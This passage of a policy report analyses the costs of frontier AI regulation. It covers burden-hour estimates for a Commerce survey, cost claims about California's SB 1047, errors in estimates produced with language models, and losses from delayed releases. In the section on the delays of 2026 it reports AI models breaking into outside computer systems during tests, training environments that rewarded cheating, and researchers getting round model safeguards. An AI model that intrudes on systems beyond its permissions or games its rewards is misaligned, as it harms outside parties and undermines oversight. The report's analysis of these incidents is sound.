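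The bureau gave no dollar figure either. It planned to run the survey under an existing approval, number 0694-0119, which covers its surveys of defence-related industries. It said the extra hours did not require any change to that approval's burden or cost estimates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's renewal notice for the approval, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), puts the total at 308,000 hours a year, or 11 hours for each of 28,000 companies. The AI survey would have added less than 2 per cent to that total, but each developer would have spent about 30 times as long as the average company. Using the existing approval saved the bureau time and meant it did not have to publish a separate calculation showing how it reached 5,000 hours.

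The Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the supporting statement for the same approval, values a company's time at $57.78 an hour, the January 2025 salary of a mid-career federal employee (grade GS-13, step 1). At that wage, the 5,000 hours would cost $288,900, or $19,260 for each of 15 companies. This leaves out benefits and overheads, although the same document adds 20 per cent for overheads to the pay of the government's own staff.

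A specialist at the reference rule's $600,000 a year costs about $288 an hour over 2,080 paid hours. At that rate, the 5,000 hours cost $1.44 million, or $96,000 per company.

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised the proposal. Developers had already answered one mandatory survey, which the bureau sent in January 2024. That survey is probably the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" that the supporting statement lists among recent surveys. The bureau's 2025 renewal request relies on the Defense Production Act and older executive orders, so revoking the 2023 order did not by itself end the bureau's power to survey AI companies. The bureau left the 308,000 hours unchanged. It received one response during the 60-day comment period on the renewal, and said the response did not address the collection.

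### What the hours leave out

The 5,000 hours cover reporting safety tests to the government, not running them. The proposal required companies to report the results of relevant red-team tests but did not require them to run any. If a developer spent $10 million on testing and one employee spent a week summarising the results, only the employee's time, about 40 hours, would count towards the burden.

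A rule that ordered new tests would be harder to classify. The definition of a collection includes requirements to "obtain" information, and a test for dangerous capabilities is arguably a way to obtain it. Either way, the agency would have to count the tests exactly once in the full analysis, as paperwork or as a separate compliance cost.

Burden hours count only time spent on paperwork, so they also leave out the cost of a possible leak, which is the expected loss from theft of the reported information. The reports would have covered the location of the largest clusters and the measures protecting model weights, which a foreign intelligence service would like to know. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, objected to sending such material by email.

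Officials also have to read what companies send. The supporting statement puts the cost of this work at $576,876 a year for four employees, but that figure covers the bureau's surveys of every industry. Four people probably could not check technical reports from 15 AI developers each quarter on top of their existing work.

### Objections without numbers

*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA), a filing from a technology trade body, claimed that the estimate of 333 hours "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved". CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. SIIA also said the estimate was too low and asked for less frequent reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members, who thought the estimate was too low, and asked for annual reports. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the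 Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* objected to the computing thresholds and the burden on open-source projects but did not dispute the estimate.

None of the three trade groups gave its own figure, though some of their members had probably filled in the January 2024 survey and knew how long it took.

The Chamber listed the staff who would have to contribute: those who run computing infrastructure, build models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, plus the lawyers who support them. If these five teams split 83 hours a quarter equally, each would spend about two working days. That seems barely enough for a first report on several models and clusters, but more than enough for a quarter in which nothing has changed.

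The Chamber also called 333 hours the maximum per company, but it is the minimum if the bureau's total of 5,000 hours is right. The figure comes from dividing that total by 15, the largest number of companies in the bureau's range.

The only dollar estimate from business seems to be in *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses*, a trade-press article from PYMNTS. In it, Peko Wan, co-chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, said companies might face "human resource costs" of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. The article does not explain how she reached those figures. She was discussing start-ups and small businesses, which the bureau did not expect the rule to reach, and her own company does not train frontier models. At $288 an hour, her range would mean roughly 2,000 to 2,800 hours a year, or one full-time specialist and perhaps part of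 another. That isn't absurd for a large developer, but there is no evidence for it. If all 15 companies spent that much, the total would still be only $9 million to $12 million a year.

### How reliable are official estimates?

Official burden estimates have a poor record. GAO examined 200 information collections, the 50 largest at each of four agencies. For 76, the agencies gave no dollar value for people's time, although OMB requires one, and OMB approved them all. In 119 collections, employees would fill in the forms for their employers, and for 84 of those the agencies left benefits such as insurance and paid leave out of the value of employees' time.

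Some of the errors were very large. In its paperwork for country-of-origin food labels, the Department of Agriculture put one record-keeping cost at $192.9 million when its own assumptions implied $463.2 million. The Department of Health and Human Services overestimated the time required for another information collection by about 12.8 million hours. Reviewers at the agencies and at OMB missed both mistakes.

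An estimate's arithmetic can be checked, but the time per response is often a guess. GAO found that agencies without data relied on professional judgement. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, assumed that a pharmacist needs five seconds to give a patient a medication guide. A distributor pointed out that some pharmacists have to print the guide first, and the agency changed the figure to three minutes, 36 times as long. Such corrections seem uncommon, since agencies recorded outreach about burden hours beyond the official notices for only 6 of the 200 collections.

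These findings make it hard to trust an unexplained round number such as 5,000, although Commerce was not one of the four agencies. They do not show that agencies always guess too low, because GAO found errors in both directions.

According to GAO, OMB's online guide now tells agencies to use "fully-loaded" wages, which include benefits, but the Bureau of Industry and Security used salary alone in its 2025 supporting statement. If benefits add 33 per cent to wages, as in one of GAO's examples, the 5,000 hours would cost about $384,000 instead of $288,900.

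### Asking language models

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) instead used language models to estimate the hours that compliance would take. Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told three models to act as compliance officers at a regulated company. The table applies the models' first-year estimates for the Commerce rule to 15 companies.

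| Source of the hours | Hours per company | Hours for 15 companies | Cost at $57.78 an hour | Cost at $288 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | 4,200 | $0.24m | $1.2m |
| Commerce Department | 333 | 5,000 | $0.29m | $1.4m |
| Grok | 380 | 5,700 | $0.33m | $1.6m |
| Claude | 1,140 | 17,100 | $0.99m | $4.9m |

Rinehart concludes from the Commerce results and two Californian examples that governments systematically underestimate compliance costs. The Commerce results support that only weakly, because one model's estimate was below the official figure of 5,000 hours, another's was 14 per cent above it, and only Claude's was far higher. The published proposal also contains the official figure, so any model that had seen the proposal could have started from it.

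Rinehart also had no record of actual hours to compare the models' answers with, which is a bigger problem. He calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the models' answers as a gut check. Tax forms would allow a proper test, because the Internal Revenue Service surveys taxpayers about how long they spend on them. If language models could predict those survey results, their estimates for a new AI rule would deserve more weight.

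### California's missing decimal point

Rinehart's larger totals come from California, where regulators had proposed new rules under the state's privacy law. The rules would require businesses to assess the risks of some uses of personal data and let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions. A state-commissioned impact assessment put the cost of the risk assessments at $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million a year after that. From these inputs, Rinehart calculates a ten-year cost of $4 billion to $7 billion at a 2 per cent discount rate.

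The inputs cannot produce that total. Without any discounting, the first year plus nine years at the higher figure comes to $765 million:

207 + (9 × 62) = 765

The lower figure gives $486 million. Discounted at 2 per cent, the range is about $0.45 billion to $0.7 billion, a tenth of Rinehart's.

His total for the rules on automated decisions is also too high by a factor of ten. The state's figures were $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year afterwards, which come to $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion at his discount rate, but he gives $18 billion to $28 billion. A single slip in the calculation probably explains both errors.

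The slip also seems to affect the totals Rinehart derived from language models. He used estimates from Claude and Grok of 400 to 580 hours for a business's first year of risk assessments and 150 to 240 hours a year after that. At the state's wage of $56.40 an hour, the ten-year cost would be about $4.7 billion to $7.4 billion if all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to comply, but Rinehart reports $47.3 billion to $74.1 billion.

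He describes the models' estimates as ten times the state's $207 million, but that figure averages three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of the businesses have to comply. If all of them comply in both calculations, the models' total is about six times the state's. That gap still matters, and most of it comes from the later years, for which the state assumed only 18 to 36 hours of work per business.

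The state's inputs are also based on a draft of the regulations. California's privacy agency narrowed it before finalising the regulations in 2025, so the final cost is probably even lower.

*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) applied the method to AB 1018, a bill on automated systems that make important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and health care. Four models estimated ten-year costs per firm of $620,000 to $8.3 million, with most between $2 million and $6 million. These totals look too high as well. The highest first-year estimate was $132,000, so a firm would have to spend about $1 million in each of the next nine years to reach $8.3 million. If the totals are too high by the same factor of ten, most firms would pay $200,000 to $600,000 over the decade.

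Rinehart's totals for the whole economy range from billions to low trillions of dollars, even if only 5 per cent of businesses have to comply. He asked the models which kinds of business the bill would cover, then multiplied the costs by the number of such businesses in California. Gemini's list had 19 kinds and Claude's had 92. Rinehart warns that the totals are sure to exceed the real cost. A frontier AI rule largely avoids this problem, because an agency could almost list the covered companies by name.

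### Burden hours for the reference rule

New York's RAISE Act is closer to the reference rule than the Commerce survey is, because it requires safety frameworks and model reports. In Rinehart's test of that law, the models estimated that a developer would spend 1,070 to 2,810 hours on compliance in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

The reference rule's budget for frameworks and model reports is $3 million to $10 million a year. At $288 an hour, that pays for roughly 700 to 2,250 hours per developer, which is similar to the models' range. The comparison is loose because the budget covers only incremental costs, while the models' estimates cover all of New York's law.

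On these figures, an agency would report about 10,000 to 34,000 burden hours a year for the industry, two to seven times the Commerce estimate. The $41 million to $620 million total already includes the cost of these hours.

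## How well did the cost claims about California's SB 1047 hold up?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill much stricter than the state laws enacted since, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In a long public debate, opponents said the bill would drive AI companies out of the state, and supporters said the burden would be small. Few people on either side estimated what the bill itself would cost. The later laws test only some of their claims, because legislators left out several of the bill's most demanding duties.

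### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing power.

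Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against sophisticated attackers, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control. Before release, SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or an infrastructure cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, it would also have had to pay for an outside audit every year. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

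The Attorney General could sue over a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones, a hundred times the limits in the New York and Illinois laws. A court could also award damages.

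Earlier versions of the bill went further. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, lists the last major changes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He also limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or imminent risk, and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Some of the changes would have raised costs, because they required developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, and auditors to follow binding rules.

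The amendment that probably did most to reduce the expected cost required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, so a developer that carelessly injured someone could have faced a lawsuit without the bill, and that liability belongs in the baseline. The incremental liability came from the Attorney General's power to act before anyone was hurt, with penalties that grew with the cost of the training run.

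### Compliance spending and liability

Neither side appears to have published an estimate of what developers would spend on compliance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, calling its requirements "premature" and saying they would duplicate federal work. It also cited a McKinsey estimate of what generative AI will add to the economy, but that value would equal the cost of the bill only if the bill blocked all of it.

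Supporters also described the bill's burden without estimating it. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure". *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a supporters' web page, gave a better reason to expect low costs, saying that many developers already took many of the precautions. This argument about the baseline is sound as far as it goes, but a cost estimate would also require knowing which developers took which precautions and what the remaining ones would cost.

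The reference rule has most of the same duties as SB 1047, so its figures give a rough idea of what the bill would have cost. On those figures, one of the smaller developers would spend about $3 million to $19 million a year. For a company that had only just crossed SB 1047's threshold, this is 3 to 19 per cent of the cost of one $100 million training run. "Light touch" is a fair description of the low end but doubtful at the high end. The range excludes the cost of SB 1047's shutdown capability, which the reference rule does not require.

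Claims about liability were more specific. OpenAI said the bill created an uncertain legal environment, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), an Encina Advisors study on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, gave a technical reason for the worry. Researchers had found in 2023 that strings of nonsense text could get past the safeguards of several leading models, so developers "might not be able to affirm that no unreasonable risk exists". That was a serious objection to a duty to give assurance. But the study is dated 12 August, three days before the amendments that Calvin describes, and a developer can take reasonable care without ruling out every attack.

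Nobody seems to have estimated the probability of a lawsuit either. If a developer had a 1 per cent chance each year of paying the maximum first penalty on a $1 billion training run, its expected penalty would be $1 million a year. A federal agency would leave that $1 million out of the social cost, since fines are transfers. It would count the cost of the developer's efforts to avoid the fine, such as hiring more lawyers or holding back a model for further tests, which could be much more than the fine.

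### Start-ups and open-weight models

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argued that young companies could not tell whether the bill covered them. In a June 2024 interview quoted by Encina Advisors, it asked whether the bill's $100 million threshold included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The June version of the bill already settled part of this. The California State Assembly's analysis describes the threshold as the cost of computing power at average cloud prices, which excludes salaries and data. Encina repeated the questions two months later.

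The final bill posed little direct threat to a small start-up. TheZvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that below the thresholds the bill "does not apply to you, at all", apart from some whistleblower protections and the duties on large computing clusters. It could still have hurt start-ups indirectly, because a start-up that builds its product on another company's model loses out if that model arrives late.

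SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with one large training run and no sales would have had to meet every requirement. The following year, a committee added a revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California State Assembly. Legislators evidently thought this part of the objection had some merit.

Open-weight models raised a harder problem because developers can't recall weights that anyone can download. Opponents feared that developers would be held responsible for whatever strangers did with their models, and the bill's early drafts gave them good reason to worry. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, a model counted as hazardous even if it became dangerous only after outside experts had modified it.

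The final bill required a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled, and it covered only harms that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled. It still required the developer to consider how others might modify the model. The extent of that duty is unclear, partly because the definition of a "covered model derivative" appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it includes some copies that a third party fine-tunes for more than $10 million but omits the far more common copies fine-tuned for less.

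Supporters pointed out that developers could publish a model's weights after testing it and reasonably finding that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. The cost therefore depended on how many models would fail the tests and how much users would have gained from those models. An estimate of either would have been more useful than general statements about open source, but nobody in the debate seems to have made one.

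### Would companies have left?

OpenAI predicted that the bill would "lead California’s world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable for AI development. In a letter that CoinGeek quotes, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, warned of a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". None of the three quantified their predictions in these statements.

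Encina Advisors went furthest, concluding that "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries would close or move away. The study's figures describe only the size of the industry. It reports that the statistical category that includes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employed 111,259 Californians in 2023 and paid them $24.0 billion, and it estimates that they paid $1.86 billion in state income tax. The category covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, so many of these people do not work on AI.

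To estimate a bill's cost from the size of an industry, an analyst needs to know what share of the industry would leave. California would lose about $19 million a year if 1 per cent of the income tax went with departing workers, and $930 million if half of it did. Encina did not choose a percentage and said the loss was difficult to quantify. The study also makes an arithmetical mistake, describing growth in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32 per cent increase when it is 132 per cent.

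Moving out of California might not have helped a company much. The bill defined a developer by the model it trained, regardless of where the company was based. A firm that moved to Texas would probably still have had to comply unless it stopped selling to Californians.

Most of this argument about developers leaving California doesn't matter to a federal agency. When a developer moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses tax revenue and Texas gains it. The national cost is the expense of moving, plus whatever the researchers lose by working farther from other AI companies. A federal rule would also remove the reason to move between states.

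### Anthropic, the governor and the state budget

Anthropic at first declined to support the bill "in its current form" and proposed amendments. CoinGeek reports that it objected in particular to the Frontier Model Division and to lawsuits before any harm had occurred. After Wiener removed the division and narrowed the provision for such lawsuits, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". It described the new text as halfway between its own proposal and the original bill.

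Anthropic's letter was a rare case of a developer weighing the bill's costs against its benefits, and the company's view changed when the bill was amended. The letter deserves some weight because the bill would have bound Anthropic. But Anthropic already had a published safety policy, so complying may have cost it less than it would have cost some rivals. A company with that advantage can gain from a rule even if the rule is expensive for everybody.

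In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, while ignoring whether anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. In cost-benefit terms, he thought some of the spending would add little safety. That objection could hold even if the total cost were small, and the quoted passage does not claim that it would be large.

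He then asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, took no position on any bill. It recommended more transparency and urged states to harmonise their rules to reduce the burden on developers.

The legislature's fiscal analyses estimate the effect on the state budget, so they don't help with private costs. The committee's analysis of SB 53 estimates that running a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour and lists unknown enforcement costs for the Labor Commissioner, but it doesn't estimate what developers would spend. A more ambitious regime would cost the state more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office examined a proposed ballot measure under which officials would register AI companies, review their plans and evaluate proposed increases in AI capability. It expected administration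 and enforcement to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties. It also said the measure could affect tax revenue by changing how AI companies operate in California.

### What the later laws can test

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. If developers comply with these laws cheaply, that is evidence against the broadest claim, that any state law on frontier AI would ruin the industry. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, as the comparison below shows.

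| Provision in SB 1047 | Later state laws |
|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | None of the three requires it |
| Yearly outside audit | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developers follow their own published frameworks |
| Penalties of 10 and then 30 per cent of training computation cost | New York and Illinois: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | None in California or New York |
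| All duties apply above $100 million of computing power | Heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which reviews all three laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". Support from a think tank that usually favours light regulation suggests that many people who would have opposed SB 1047 can tolerate these laws, but it isn't evidence that they would have tolerated SB 1047.

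Developers' safety practices had also changed. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises, in May 2024, and by 2026 the major developers had safety frameworks. A duty to publish a framework would therefore have cost more in 2024 than in 2026, though SB 1047's supporters were right that some of the work was already under way. Lawmakers may have caused part of the change, if companies adopted these practices because they expected a law.

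Withheld models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, about three months after SB 53 took effect. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. That capability explains the decision far better than SB 53, which lets developers set their own standards. Attributing every restricted release in 2026 to SB 53 would greatly overstate the law's cost.

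Developers' departures from California would need to be interpreted with similar care, because companies also move for cheaper housing and electricity and for lower taxes. A useful test would track where each developer's staff worked before and after January 2026, and compare the models it offered in California with those it offered elsewhere. Enforcement is no better a guide so far, because a year without lawsuits could mean that developers comply easily or that investigators have barely started.

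### Using estimates from interested parties

An agency writing a federal rule would receive letters much like these. The most useful parts of the SB 1047 debate were objections to particular clauses, because people could check them against the text and legislators could sometimes fix the clause. For example, fears about fine-tuning led to a dollar threshold. The prediction that engineers would leave was not tied to any clause that legislators could amend.

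The agency can't ignore developers' cost figures just because they have an interest in the rule, since developers know what testing and security cost them and outsiders mostly don't. It could ask each company how much staff time, computing power and outside fees its last major release required, and how much more the proposed rule would require. With about 15 companies, it could compare the answers and query any that stood out. It could also check them against what the companies tell investors about the same costs, since companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors.

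Supporters should have to meet the same standard. If a group says developers already do most of what a rule requires, the agency should ask which developers and duties it means and what evidence it has. The agency should also check which version of the rule each estimate describes. The Encina study, for example, was out of date within three days.

The agency should build a wide range from staff, prices and explicit assumptions rather than take the midpoint between the two sides. If trade groups predict ruin and sponsors promise little burden, and neither has a method, averaging their claims has no sound basis. The range would be easier to defend in court, and companies that disagreed with it would have to say which assumption was wrong.

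## What does it cost to delay a model?

The estimate of $41 million to $620 million a year for complying with the reference rule leaves out the cost of releasing models late, which could easily be larger. Most users lose little if a rule delays one model by three months, because they can keep using something nearly as good. But if every model is three months late for a decade, the loss could reach billions of dollars a year. Developers could avoid much of that delay by running the tests while they are still developing the model.

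### Lost sales and lost value

Suppose a million people pay $30 a month for a rival's model and would switch to a new one at the same price. The new model is worth $50 a month to each of them, and the rival's is worth $45. If the release is delayed by a month, the developer loses $30 million in sales and the rival keeps that $30 million. Together, the users lose $5 million in value. If the two models cost the same to run, that $5 million is the whole loss to society.

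An agency therefore needs to measure the cost of delay by the new model's added value over the best one already available, not by the developer's lost revenue. It also shouldn't add interest on the money spent on training (about $17 million over three months at 7 per cent, for a model that cost $1 billion to train). The developer has spent that money whether or not the model comes out on time, and the value of the lost use already measures the cost of the delay.

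The loss to society can also be larger than the developer's loss, because developers don't collect all the value that users get. This matters most when no rival model is nearly as good. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, so a three-month delay would have left users with nothing as good for those three months.

Delaying one company's model can also raise the price of a competitor's. The software developer Simon Willison argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol forced Anthropic to keep its best model, Claude Fable 5, in its subscriptions. Anthropic had planned to charge for it only by usage, and might have done so if a rule had held back GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the extra money customers paid would have been a transfer to Anthropic, but anyone who gave up Fable 5 because of the price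 would have suffered a real loss.

### One late release

If one release slips and its successor arrives on time, the formula is simple:

loss = v × d

The cost of delaying a model is v × d, where v is the model's extra yearly value over the best alternative and d is the delay in years. If v is $1 billion, a one-month delay costs $83 million and a three-month delay costs $250 million. This formula suits an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act because such an order would apply to a single model.

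Even the $250 million estimate holds only if no rival catches up during those three months. Epoch AI found that the leading model on its index had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept the lead for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If an equally good rival appears after seven weeks, the loss stops growing at about $134 million.

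The seven-week figure slightly overstates competition, because companies also overtake their own models. In Epoch AI's table, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, which the company had released exactly seven weeks earlier. More importantly, rivals' models limit the loss from a delay only if they come out on time, and a rule that covers all 15 developers could delay them too.

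### Every release late

Now suppose that every release comes out d years late. At any date, users have the models they would otherwise have had d years earlier. If the benefits of frontier AI grow at a continuous rate g, users get e^(−gd) of the benefits they would have had at that date, so:

share of benefits lost = 1 − e^(−gd)

This share is the same at every date, so it is also the share of present value lost, whatever the discount rate. With 30 per cent annual growth and a three-month delay, it is about 7 per cent. Roughly speaking, each year's releases add 30 per cent to the benefits, and each addition arrives a quarter of a year late.

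The table applies the formula to the reference rule's three delay cases. It assumes the benefits start at $10 billion a year, net of the cost of running the models, and grow by 30 per cent a year for ten years. The $10 billion is a placeholder, and the dollar results rise or fall in proportion to it.

| Delay to every release | Share of benefits lost | Present value of loss over ten years | Annualised cost |
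|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One month | 2.5% | $9.8bn at 7%, $12.7bn at 3% | $1.4bn to $1.5bn |
| Three months | 7.2% | $29bn at 7%, $37bn at 3% | $4.1bn to $4.4bn |

A one-month delay would cost more than the high case for compliance if the benefits started at more than about $4.5 billion a year. But at 10 per cent growth, the annualised cost of a three-month delay falls from $4.1 billion to about $0.4 billion (at a 7 per cent discount rate), which is less than the high case for compliance.

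The formula also assumes that the delay stays constant. It would grow if developers couldn't start work on one model until they had released the previous one. Four successive three-month delays would then put the fifth model at least a year behind, and a year's delay at 30 per cent growth loses 26 per cent of the benefits. But developers don't seem to wait for one release before starting on the next model. OpenAI had planned large training runs for future versions of its Astra model before it released the first version, and a developer can usually keep using an unreleased model in its own research.

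Growth in a developer's computing power could also shorten a delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides its computing power between research on more capable models, safety research and customers. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Halving the computing power for capability research adds 4.1 months if the developer's total computing power doubles every six months, and 7.5 months if the total stays fixed. Gan measures the cost of delay by the services that customers lose, not by the developer's revenue.

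In Gan's model, the cost of a delay stops growing once the slower developer reaches the endpoint and catches up. The table has no endpoint, so the losses it shows increase every year. An agency that expected developers to catch up would have to specify when, and its estimate of the cost would be lower.

### Testing during development

A test delays a release only if it is still running when the developer would otherwise have launched the model:

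delay = testing time − time from the first testable version to the planned launch

Testing delays a model only if it takes longer than the time left before the planned launch. If a developer has a nearly finished model eight weeks before launch, six weeks of tests cause no delay, and ten weeks of tests cause a delay of two weeks. Developers need some of the time before launch anyway to build safeguards and prepare the product. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

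Some of the delay may happen even without the reference rule. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's client alert, recommends that developers consider allowing for this access in their release timelines. If a developer does, a month of testing under the reference rule could take place during the same period and add no delay. The original proposal was for 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House shortened it after concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness.

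Even with parallel testing, developers would have to repeat some tests on the final version, because training in the last few weeks can change how a model behaves. Fixing a model that fails a test also takes time. If 10 per cent of models fail and each failure adds a month, the average delay is three days. The Future Society assumed in its compliance memo that developers would have to repeat 90 per cent of assessments for the largest models. If each repeat took a month, the average delay would be 27 days, close to the reference rule's middle case.

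Safety work can slow research even if nobody waits for a test result. OpenAI now runs automated monitors on much of its training and testing, with an overhead of roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If a developer monitored all its research at that rate without adding computing power, the amount left for research would fall to 83 per cent of its previous level. In Gan's model, that would stretch the 18 months to about 19. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because OpenAI does not monitor everything and Gan's parameters are assumptions.

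### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. The table takes its dates and causes from two posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. Developers call the practice tasks and their settings *environments*.

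| What stopped or slowed | Length | Cause | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test | "Great cost and delays to frontier research", with no figures |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Held until 28 August | New security requirements after the same incident | None reported |
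| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month, from April | Flawed environments, including some that rewarded cheating | Two new models by 9 June |
| Anthropic: Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | A US export-control order | Customers lost the model for 19 days |
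| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Claude models got into real computer systems during tests | None reported |

Most of these delays affected training, while products stayed on sale. OpenAI's customer-facing work continued through the two-week pause, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI says the pause "did not halt all research". Some of the effect will therefore show up only in the release dates of later models, if at all. Anthropic's freeze in April left no obvious gap in its releases. Epoch AI's table lists Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June. They might have come out sooner without the freeze, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell.

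A training pause may even help current customers, because it frees chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has exceeded capacity. If Anthropic used idle training chips to serve more customers, their gain would offset part of the cost of the pause. Neither company mentions doing this in its posts.

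Fable 5 is the clearest case of customers losing a model. Three days after its launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it because Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched the model off for everyone. It restored access after training a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, a drawback for users that outlasted the suspension.

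Anthropic's revenue kept growing, though it might have grown faster without the suspension. Its annual rate was more than $47 billion when Fable 5 launched, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, and more than $65 billion in July, according to an investor newsletter, Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. At the $47 billion rate, Anthropic would take in about $2.4 billion in 19 days, but it could lose only part of that because its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

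The loss to society was probably even smaller. Fable 5 scored 161.0 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, scored 161.3. By that measure, the suspended model added no value over the best alternative. But a benchmark average is a crude guide to what users would pay, and some of them presumably found Fable 5 much better for their own work.

FutureSearch, a forecaster, cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its stock-market listing by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. It thought the main problem was having to disclose the order to investors, rather than losing customers. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such sudden interventions have a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. If he is right, an order against one model can delay others that it doesn't cover,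 but I can find no release that a developer is known to have held back for this reason.

### Why routine review would be different

These episodes are a poor guide to the delay a federal rule would cause. After an incident, a developer has to stop planned work, find out what went wrong and build new controls before it can restart. A routine review, by contrast, has a known length, so a developer can plan for it. Some of the work in 2026 was also a one-off. OpenAI rebuilt the isolation around its training systems, and Anthropic overhauled the software that runs its training environments. Both should be able to build on that work next time.

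Companies also chose most of these pauses themselves, presumably because they thought carrying on would be worse. A review of every model would delay even those that nobody is worried about. Delaying those models would bring little benefit, and an agency that studied only the pauses of 2026 would miss the cost of doing so.

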